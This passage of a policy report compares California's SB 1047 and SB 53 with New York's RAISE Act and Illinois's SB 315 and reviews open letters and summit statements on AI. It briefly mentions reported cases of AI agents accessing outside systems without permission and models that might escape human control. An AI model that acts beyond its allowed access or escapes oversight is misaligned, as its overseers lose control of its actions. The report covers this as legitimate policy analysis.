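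The governor's group recommended in its final report in June 2025 that companies disclose how they manage risk and report serious incidents. It also favoured stronger whistleblower protection and independent evaluation of safety practices. Wiener then expanded SB 53 to match, adding requirements for safety plans, incident reports and, from 2030, outside audits. CalChamber and other trade groups opposed the larger bill unless he amended it.

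In August, 34 organisations and companies sent the Assembly a joint letter of support, which Encode (2025) published. The signers included the Future of Life Institute, the California Federation of Labor Unions, the Iron Workers and Common Sense Media. They endorsed the bill "as amended on July 17th" and defended its main provisions by quoting Governor Newsom's experts. A union and a safety group could both sign this argument because neither had written it from its own point of view, and Newsom would find it awkward to dismiss because it relied on his own experts.

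### The late amendments

Within a month of that letter, legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). They removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered.

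Another amendment narrowed when a developer must report the theft of model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. In July the bill required a developer to report any theft that could create a safety risk. By September the developer had to report a theft only if someone was hurt or killed. At least one change made the bill stricter, lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

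It is hard to say who was responsible for each change. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics all took part in the discussions, but Wiener's staff would not say who had asked for particular edits.

The episode shows a weakness of identical text. The 34 signers had endorsed a bill with audits, and the committee still listed them all as supporters after the audits were removed. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to revise their positions, since the amendments had appeared only the week before. Alexandra Tsalidis, who had signed for the Future of Life Institute, told the Public Press that the theft of model weights should be a "huge, huge red flag" for the authorities even before anyone is hurt.

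The letter did not specify which provisions the signers considered essential, as a shared list of minimum demands would have. If the unions and safety groups had agreed in advance to oppose any version without audits, negotiators would have had to weigh losing their support against pleasing industry. The threat might have saved the audits, but it might also have left California without a law.

Anthropic endorsed the amended bill in September, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. In its letter, the company preferred SB 53's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as compliant with state rules, and Google took no public position. Meta launched a political action committee to resist AI regulation. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.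 He called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### How the bills compare

The table compares the final version of SB 1047 with SB 53 as Newsom signed it, except that SB 1047's reporting deadline comes from the June 2024 version.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue |
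| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; do not release a model with an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
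| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing emergency services office |
| Registered opponents | 165 | 9, including 4 that wanted amendments |

SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information. It sets no standard for how safe a model must be. A developer violates the law by failing to publish or report required information, misleading the public, or not following its own framework. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* stresses that the bill creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

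The coalitions behind the two bills differed less than the bills' texts did. SB 53 had more than 50 registered supporters. Child-safety groups such as Mothers Against Media Addiction and several privacy organisations joined, while SAG-AFTRA, UFCW and the National Organization for Women were not on its final list of supporters. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor, but some of the same people were involved. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel in 2024, signed the 2025 letter for Encode.

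### Which explanation fits best?

Comparing the two bills is most useful for ruling out explanations for the veto. Both bills singled out models by computing power, which Newsom had criticised, and both concentrated on catastrophic risk, which EFF and the House Democrats had criticised. Newsom still signed SB 53 in 2025, so neither feature can by itself have caused him to veto SB 1047.

SB 53's weaker text explains more of the difference in outcome. The bill dropped the provisions companies had fought hardest, including liability for harm, the ban on risky releases and, eventually, the audits. CalChamber moved from outright opposition to asking for amendments and thanked Wiener for improvements. This softer opposition is hard to treat as a separate cause, because legislators had weakened the bill partly to obtain it. Opponents also had less reason to spend money and use up favours to stop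 a law that would burden them little.

The governor's experts probably also helped SB 53 pass. If he had vetoed a bill based on their report, he would have been rejecting advice he had asked for. Both supporters and opponents had to argue from the report, and CalChamber quoted its warning against thresholds based on a developer's size. But legislators used a revenue threshold despite that warning, and they removed audits even though the experts had stressed independent evaluation. Pressure to soften the bill seems to have outweighed the report, at least on audits.

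The governor's office also took part in the negotiations before the final vote in 2025, which was new if Wiener's complaint about 2024 is accurate. Wiener could therefore learn what Newsom would accept while there was still time to amend the bill. A panel of experts is only one way to start such talks.

A better coalition is the least convincing explanation for the different outcomes. The 2024 coalition already had unions, actors, parents, women's groups and leading scientists, and was arguably the broader of the two. Its breadth may have helped the bill through the legislature, which would fit Junk's finding that varied coalitions do better on crowded issues. But neither the coalition nor the polls persuaded Newsom. The sponsors claimed that 77% of California voters supported the bill, and a poll whose wording both sides helped write found 62% in favour and 25% against.

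There is little sign that the arrival of more privacy groups in 2025 made a difference. Oakland Privacy joined SB 53's supporters when the bill contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protection. EFF, whose criticism of SB 1047 was more detailed, is not on SB 53's list of supporters.

Other changes between the two decisions could each have made Newsom more willing to sign, even if the text had stayed the same. In 2024 he could point to the federal AI Safety Institute as a source of guidance on national security risks. By 2025 Donald Trump was president and hostile to state AI laws, and Newsom presented SB 53 as a way of "pressing the federal government to act on national standards". The experts also reported growing evidence that models could help novices with weapons and might escape human control.

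The two California bills cannot show whether the text or the process mattered more, because Newsom never had to decide on SB 1047's wording with his own experts' support, or on SB 53's wording with no experts at all. Comparing them also cannot show whether separate demands would have worked better, since advocates united behind one frontier-model bill in both years. New York offers a rough check on the role of the text. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign a stricter bill only after legislators accepted a rewrite based on California's law, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

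## What happened when other states copied California's law?

New York and Illinois enacted laws on frontier models within about nine months of California's SB 53, and both took much of their wording from it. New York's governor used California's text to weaken a stricter bill, while Illinois legislators started from the same text and added the outside audits that California and New York had dropped. Two safety groups also backed similar bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, but none of those states had passed a comparable law by July 2026, when Illinois became the third state to do so.

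These three laws are the closest thing AI policy has to a test of identical text, but the test is imperfect. The statutes share definitions and whole clauses but differ elsewhere, and Democratic governors signed all three. The states also copied one another, which is a little different from several groups agreeing on a text in advance.

### What New York changed

New York Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with a memo arguing that AI developers should have to have a safety plan, get a third party to review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The final law kept the requirements for a safety plan and incident disclosure.

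Legislators, not the governor, removed the outside review and the whistleblower protection before passing the bill in June 2025. The review had met fierce opposition, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-model rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Bores said that existing labour law covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

The bill still went well beyond the law California adopted three months later. It would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul complained in a memo that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports.

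MultiState reports that New York's governor, Hochul, threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless California's law replaced its entire text. She and Bores reached a compromise using "chapter amendments", a procedure in which the governor signs the bill that legislators passed and they then pass a second bill containing the agreed changes. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the amendments the following March. The amending law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the article that legislators had approved in June.

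Most of the comparison below comes from MultiState and from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

| | Passed in June 2025 | After the governor's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for who is covered | Over $100 million in computing costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Small models trained to imitate large ones | Covered | Not covered |
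| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer may not release them | No ban; large developers publish a summary of their risk assessments |
| Scale of harm the law addresses | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
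| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Public report on each new model | Not required | Required |
| Ownership statement and fees to fund the regulator | Not required | Required of large developers |

Hochul's stated reason explains only part of this. Vagueness could justify changing a definition, but it doesn't explain why she cut a $10 million fine by 90%. She may also have wanted uniform rules. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that differences between the two states' bills had raised concern about conflicting requirements on opposite coasts. Developers that operate nationwide had an interest in the rewrite, but that does not prove they persuaded her, and the reported demand for California's text came from Hochul herself.

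The ban on risky releases was the most important provision advocates lost. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar ban. Without SB 53, Hochul might have signed something closer to the June text, or she might have vetoed the bill as Newsom did. Because of California's law, she had a milder alternative to demand, but Bores also had a fallback that another Democratic governor had already accepted.

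Advocates also made some gains. The new text kept the 72-hour deadline, whereas California allows 15 days. It also covers the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, which the June version did not. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements, so it could tighten some duties without another vote in the legislature. California's equivalent agency can only recommend changes to the law's definitions.

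Other states also copied one of California's late concessions, which limits the duty to report stolen model weights to cases where someone is hurt or killed. New York's law has the same limit, and so does Illinois's, according to *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a guide to the three statutes by the accounting firm KPMG. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is stricter than California's, but in a case of theft the 72 hours do not begin until the theft has injured someone.

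Two other late amendments from Sacramento spread in the same way, the higher revenue threshold and the lower casualty count.

### How Illinois added audits

Illinois legislators had several bills to choose from in early 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) would have created a law with the same name as California's and a public computing service called ILCompute. Representative Daniel Didech proposed a broader bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which combined audits of frontier developers with a requirement that large chatbot providers publish plans for protecting children.

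California and New York require developers to publish safety protocols and transparency reports. Senator Bill Cunningham's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have given developers that published such documents protection from liability for critical harm, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill shows that advocates who promote a template cannot control what others add to it.

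SB 315 was the bill that passed. The Senate replaced its entire text with a floor amendment and approved it on 21 May, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. The House passed it the following week with no votes against. Capitol News Illinois reported that legislators had modelled the bill on the New York and California laws, hoping to advance a national standard. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

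Some of the borrowing is visible in the wording. The findings of one Illinois bill include a long sentence about developers "taking due care" that matches one in New York's law except for the name of the legislature and a "but" where New York has "and". Another Illinois bill, SB 315, defines "affiliate" the same way New York does, but that is weak evidence of borrowing because lawyers constantly reuse such definitions.

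Where California and New York differed, Illinois's SB 315 usually adopted the stricter rule. Its 72-hour deadline and higher fines come from New York, and its whistleblower protection comes from California. It requires large developers to renew their ownership statements every year, while New York requires this every two years. SB 315 also requires audits.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check whether they are complying with their safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also requires auditors to be competent and screened for conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. According to the law firm Akerman, the audit requirement is attractive because California and New York make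 companies publish safety plans but have no clear way of verifying that companies follow them.

An important limit of the audits is that each developer writes its own framework. Suppose a company promises to test whether each new model can help someone make a biological weapon. If it skips the test, an auditor can report the failure. But if it runs the test with a very lenient standard for what counts as dangerous, the auditor may have nothing to report.

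OpenAI's support probably helped SB 315 pass. The company had sought an alternative to state rules in 2025, but it endorsed the bill a year later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI calling it one of the strongest laws of its kind. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI also backed the three states' shared approach, under the name "reverse federalism", as a route to a national standard.

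Events may have mattered as much. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that even the Trump administration then briefly considered government review before release. Illinois legislators were debating audits weeks later. The shared text may have helped by settling most other questions, such as which companies to cover, so that supporters could concentrate on adding audits. None of this shows which factor was decisive. Delaying the audits until 2028 also made them easier to accept, and it gives an auditing profession time to develop and opponents time to seek changes.

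### The three laws compared

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) described all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table lists the main clauses, based on New York's statute and analyses by Davis Wright Tremaine, KPMG and the Future of Privacy Forum.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
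|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Heaviest duties | Above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| Report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
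| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership statement and fees | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Right for individuals to sue over violations | No, apart from whistleblowers | No | No |
| Local AI rules on the same subject | Barred | Not mentioned | Barred |
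| Federal standard a developer may follow instead | Must be substantially equivalent | Same | Must also require audits at least as rigorous |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits in 2028 |

Lawyers read these similarities differently. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have in effect created a national standard, since no leading developer will stay out of all of them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Each description fits part of the table. A developer can probably write one safety framework for all three states, but it must send incident reports to three different agencies, pay fees in two states and hire an auditor for one.

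### The campaigns in Republican states

Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, two safety groups that had worked to pass SB 53, promoted similar bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee in early 2026. Republican legislators introduced the bills in all three states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) used public records to reconstruct how the groups had campaigned.

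In Nebraska, they hired the same lobbying firm within days of each other and spent nearly $50,000 between January and mid-March. A Republican introduced the Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act on 15 January, days after the lobbyists registered. The bill would have made companies that operate AI chatbots publish safety plans and set up a formal system for reducing risks.

Encode AI gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, days before he introduced a very similar bill. Encode AI also paid for a poll that found broad support, then cited the results in mass text messages urging voters to contact their legislators. In Tennessee, the two groups ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which promoted its own poll.

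The Examiner, a conservative outlet, presented all this as a coordinated effort by organisations with ties to the Left. It pointed out that Encode AI's founder had said in 2023 most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors, and its head had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Encode AI replied that it is nonpartisan and works with policymakers in both parties. The Secure AI Project said the public overwhelmingly supported such rules, which was probably why so many elected officials had approached it.

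The records leave little doubt that the two groups coordinated, but groups that want the same bill often do. The records do not show that the sponsors were indifferent to the bills, and hiring a lobbyist just before a bill appears is normal. The donation to Fiefia looks worse, although a group might well give money to a legislator who already agreed with it. The Tennessee campaign was the easiest to attack because organisations based in Washington and San Francisco were running it under a local name.

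Well-known local allies would have partly answered that charge. The Examiner's account mentions no church, union or conservative family organisation working with the two groups in any of the three states. Conservative groups elsewhere were already demanding compulsory testing of frontier models, so suitable partners existed. Research on lobbying suggests that one recognisably different ally might have helped more than a second safety group with the same lobbyists.

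The White House also opposed the bills. President Trump had signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. The Examiner reports that his administration tried to curb the efforts in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee.

None of the three had enacted a comparable law on frontier models by July, when Illinois became the third state with one, after California and New York. The American Enterprise Institute was still covering those same three states in October. That count does not rule out narrower laws, such as ones on children's use of chatbots. Federal pressure seems to have worked in Utah, at least. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* lists Utah, Colorado and Texas as states where the order rolled back or narrowed legislation,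 and adds that it did not stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

A threat from a Republican president carries more weight with Republican legislators. Fortune (2026) reported that Mary Edly-Allen, the Democratic sponsor of the Illinois bill, dismissed the threat. At the signing ceremony, Pritzker criticised Congress and the president for failing to pass something similar, according to the Springfield Business Journal. Defying Trump did these Democrats little harm with their own voters and may have helped them. The shared text therefore spread quickly among states that were already willing to regulate, but it did little to persuade the others.

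### Floor or ceiling?

Advocates hope that a shared text will set a minimum that each new state can strengthen, and Illinois's experience supports that hope. The danger is that later governors may refuse to sign anything stronger than the weakest version already in force, a fear that New York's experience supports.

Both effects can occur because companies and legislators respond to different laws. A company that operates in all three states has to satisfy the strictest version of each clause. If it reports every incident within 72 hours to comply with New York and Illinois law, it also meets California's 15-day limit. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned in his congressional testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that one or two large states would force firms nationwide to follow the most aggressive rules. If he is right, a weak law in one state does not undo a strong one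 in another.

A governor deciding whether to sign a bill can look for the mildest law that still counts as action. Hochul could cite SB 53 as proof that a large Democratic state with a major AI industry had accepted weaker rules. Although the strictest law matters most once the laws are in force, the weakest enacted one matters most while a bill is being negotiated. The order in which states pass laws is therefore important to advocates. If a stronger law had passed first, Hochul would have had a different text to copy, though Newsom's veto of SB 1047 suggests that passing one would have been hard.

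The best evidence for the pessimistic view comes from CSIS, which compared state bills and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones, which reflected what companies already did, had become law. New York's statute similarly includes a finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". A law that only codified existing practice would be easy for other states to copy but would change little.

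These laws are somewhat stronger than voluntary promises, which a company can abandon whenever it likes. New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework or for making a materially misleading statement about following it. The American Enterprise Institute defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also treats SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for stronger policies later. For a company just above the revenue threshold, though, the highest fine in New York or Illinois is 0.6% of a year's revenue.

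Illinois is so far the only state that has clearly raised the minimum requirements. Its audits also matter to people in California and New York because developers must publish the results. Other states may not follow. According to CSIS, a Michigan bill would require audits but was not close to passing in mid-2026, while a Massachusetts bill would only make developers disclose whether they had used outside evaluators. No state had revived SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the three laws bans releasing a dangerous model. Legislators have been willing to add checks on whether companies follow their plans, but have not set a standard for how safe a model must be.

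The shared text also still covers only a narrow set of harms. All three laws address catastrophes in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A program that wrongly turned away 10,000 tenants would not count. Didech, SB 315's House sponsor, had tried to combine frontier rules with child protection in his earlier bill, but the law that passed covers only frontier models. Safety groups can improve this template from state to state, but civil rights and child-safety groups gain almost nothing from it unless they get something else in return.

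That narrowness probably made the laws easier to pass, and it does not prevent other groups from winning their own laws. The duties in New York's statute are in addition to those under any other law, so a civil rights group could still pursue a separate act on housing discrimination that applies to the same company.

Similar wording also carries a legal risk. If a court strikes down a clause in one state, opponents can use the ruling against its copies elsewhere. New York's law, unlike California's, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this limit could help the law survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts how far states may burden interstate trade. This small departure from the shared text may have made New York's law safer from such a challenge than California's.

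The Illinois legislators also tried to stop a weaker federal rule from replacing their audits. A developer may follow a federal standard instead of the state's only if the federal standard requires audits at least as rigorous. This condition binds state officials but not Congress. A draft bill in Congress from June 2026 would turn the three states' approach into federal law.

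## What have open letters and summit statements achieved?

Since 2023, open letters about AI have influenced what officials talk about and occasionally the words they use, but it is hard to trace any AI law to one of these letters with confidence. The letters have also united people who have never backed the same law, because a letter needs only willing signers, while a bill needs a sponsor, a majority and a signature from a governor or president.

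The table compares ten of these texts. Word counts are approximate for the longer ones and leave out notes and signatures.

| Statement | Length | Main demand | Signers | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 600 words | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months | Over 30,000 people | No pause; twelve EU lawmakers responded to it |
| Ethics reply, March 2023 | Short essay | Make companies open and accountable for existing systems | Four researchers | No clear result |
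| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Hundreds, including the heads of three leading AI companies | The European Commission's president quoted it |
| Bletchley letter, October 2023 | Open letter | Give workers and affected communities a say | Over 100 organisations and individuals | No visible change to the summit |
| *Within Bounds*, Paris, February 2025 | Five demands | Limit AI's environmental impact | Over 100 organisations | Governments and companies formed a coalition on the subject, probably planned earlier |
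| Red lines call, September 2025 | 180 words | Agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026 | Over 300 people and 90 organisations | Workshops with diplomats; no agreement by early December 2026 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 30 words | Ban superintelligence until scientists and the public support it | Over 100,000 people | Reappeared as a clause in the Pro-Human declaration |
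| Pro-Human declaration, March 2026 | 850 words | 33 principles | 908 people and 313 organisations | No law clearly traceable to it |
| Self-improvement statement, September 2026 | 400 words | Limit AI that improves itself | 22 organisations and 9 people after four days | No clear result yet |
| Anthropic statement, November 2026 | Public statement | Recognise that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" | Over 1,000 people | Too recent to judge |

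### The pause that did not happen

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Over 30,000 people signed the letter (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, *Views on AI aren't binary*, 2024). No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk signed the letter and then launched his own AI company, xAI (AFP, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026).

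The letter also contained a longer list of requests that drew much less attention, including watermarks for synthetic media, audits, liability for harm and tracking of large computing clusters. Some of these ideas later appeared in legislation. SB 1047 would have made cluster operators identify certain customers, and the EU AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic content. But researchers and officials had been discussing most of these ideas before March 2023, so the overlap is weak evidence that the letter influenced the legislation.

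The letter is more clearly linked to events in Brussels, where twelve members of the European Parliament responded to it directly that April by calling for rules on powerful AI. They shared its concern about the speed of development but rejected some of its more alarmist claims. Parliament was already working on the AI Act, so the letter probably added urgency to a law that was coming anyway.

The best-known criticism came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that the letter cited in its first footnote. In a reply published within days, they accused the institute of fearmongering and hype, and pointed to harm that companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and to hold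 them accountable for what they build.

They also said they agreed with several of the letter's requests, and they had proposed something like the watermarks themselves. Bristow and colleagues find the same pattern more widely, with both camps distrusting technology companies and supporting many of the same policies. But the four researchers could not endorse the letter's account of what was wrong. Two weeks later, Gebru and other ethics researchers published their brief on general-purpose AI, and several safety researchers signed it. The two camps seem to have found it easier to agree on a specific clause in a draft law than on what the problem was.

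The idea of slowing down returned in 2026 with different supporters. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They did not request a slowdown because they thought the tools for one did not yet exist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among them. In September he called on companies to coordinate a slowdown, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly supported him, as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026) reports.

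Some rights groups also moved closer to safety advocates' positions. Fight for the Future campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), its director, Evan Greer, told people to distrust the companies but believe that the technology is dangerous, and asked for regulation that deals with both past and future harm. In 2023 a pause had been mainly a safety group's demand, but *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reports that Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian group, joined other free-expression organisations in seeking a worldwide halt to frontier AI. More than 60 organisations and experts backed such a moratorium, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

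The pause letter may have made this easier by spreading the idea, but more recent events explain the timing better. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation* (2026) attributes the pressure to researchers' warnings and to cases of the two companies' AI agents accessing outside systems without permission.

### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did leading scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. None of the three company heads had signed the pause letter, which would have required them to act, whereas the statement did not specify any action.

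Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement word for word in her annual address that September, when she proposed an international panel of experts on AI. This is unusually direct evidence that a statement influenced what an official said, but it does not show that the statement influenced the AI Act, which negotiators had been working on for two years.

The statement's link to Britain's AI summit is harder to judge. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said afterwards that his government was looking at the danger "very carefully", and he announced the summit eight days after the statement's release. But he had met the heads of the same three companies the week before the statement appeared, so both the statement and the summit may have grown out of conversations already under way.

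### Who was invited to Bletchley?

Britain held the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It had announced that the summit would focus on frontier AI, particularly the dangers of misuse and loss of control. Officials acknowledged problems such as bias and discrimination but thought other international bodies were better placed to handle them. The think tank CFG describes the same focus and says participants singled out risks in areas such as biotechnology and cybersecurity.

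Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak calling it a "missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which work on digital rights and data. The signers complained that the government had given companies a large role and pushed aside the workers and communities most affected by AI. Their examples included people fired or unfairly profiled for a loan by an algorithm.

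The published guest list supports part of this complaint, since it included no trade unions. But the government invited prominent organisations from both camps, so the division between them did not decide who got in. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation attended from one camp, and the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute from the other.

Three of the four sessions on risks on the summit's first day dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth had to cover all other risks, including those to elections, bias, crime and global inequality. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed mentions privacy, fairness and human rights, but the work it led to was mainly about the safety of frontier models.

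So the summit's agenda matched the division between the camps, but that does not show that their dispute caused it. The government chose the scope months earlier and had its own reasons for keeping it narrow. China and the United States could both sign a declaration about catastrophic misuse, while an agreement on workplace surveillance would have been much harder to reach. The letter also came too late to change the programme, which officials had already published.

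An earlier joint request might still have helped unions get invited. Safety groups had better access to the organisers, and the government could have added a few seats for unions with little trouble. If both camps had asked for those seats together over the summer, Sunak could have refused only by turning down both. There is no public evidence that they made a joint request, and little reason to think one would have changed the subject of the meeting.

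### How later summits changed the subject

The governments that met in Seoul in May 2024 stayed close to Bletchley's agenda. Twenty-seven of them and the EU agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. They did not adopt CFG's earlier proposal to prohibit AI agents capable of long-term planning until someone proves them safe.

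France widened the agenda for its summit in Paris in February 2025 to include jobs, the environment and AI in the public interest. Over 100 organisations signed a civil-society statement, *Within Bounds*, with five demands on AI's environmental impact, such as ending the use of fossil fuels to power it. At the summit, governments, companies and international bodies launched a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI. The signers were probably supporting a decision the host had already made, since France had put sustainability on the programme and a coalition with about 90 partners takes time to assemble.

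This time safety advocates felt left out. Amodei called Paris a "missed opportunity", the same phrase that unions and rights groups had used about Bletchley. About 60 countries signed the final declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Between 2023 and 2025 each camp's subject was near the centre of one summit and near the edge of another, and a change of host explains that better than anything either camp wrote.

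India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had suggested that governments use it to endorse a first set of prohibitions. The organisers held their own meeting in Delhi that week, but their list of the campaign's achievements includes no such endorsement.

Civil-society groups often publish their views around a meeting, when the hosts have already fixed the programme. For example, a children's coalition issued its demands on 6 July 2026, just before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Five other coalitions published a joint report at the end of the month, which the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) presents as advice for future dialogues. That report came too late to affect the first dialogue, but it might influence the second more than a protest letter on the eve of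 the meeting would.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, launched a call for AI red lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They use "red line" to mean something that AI must never do, or that nobody may use it for, anywhere. They asked governments to agree on these prohibitions, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026.

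People from both camps signed the call, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Kate Crawford, a prominent critic of the AI industry's social and environmental harms. Other signers include Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief; the director of Reporters Without Borders; OpenAI's chief scientist; several Chinese research institutes; and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

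The signatories did not have to agree on where the lines should be. The organisers suggest examples, from AI control of nuclear weapons to mass surveillance, but say the campaign does not endorse any specific ones. Gizmodo mocked this in *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, observing that the call leaves the details, which are the hard part, to governments.

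With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have reached no such agreement. The organisers had hoped that by now the UN General Assembly would be inviting negotiations or a group of willing countries would have begun them. The nearest thing to negotiations among willing countries was a joint appeal that leaders published in September (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body.

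The campaigners welcomed the appeal but did not treat it as a success. Three days after Finland published it, they joined AI Safety Connect, which organises AI safety meetings alongside summits, in asking those governments to open negotiations "now". AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) also urges the governments to limit recursive self-improvement (AI making itself more capable) until developers can do it safely.

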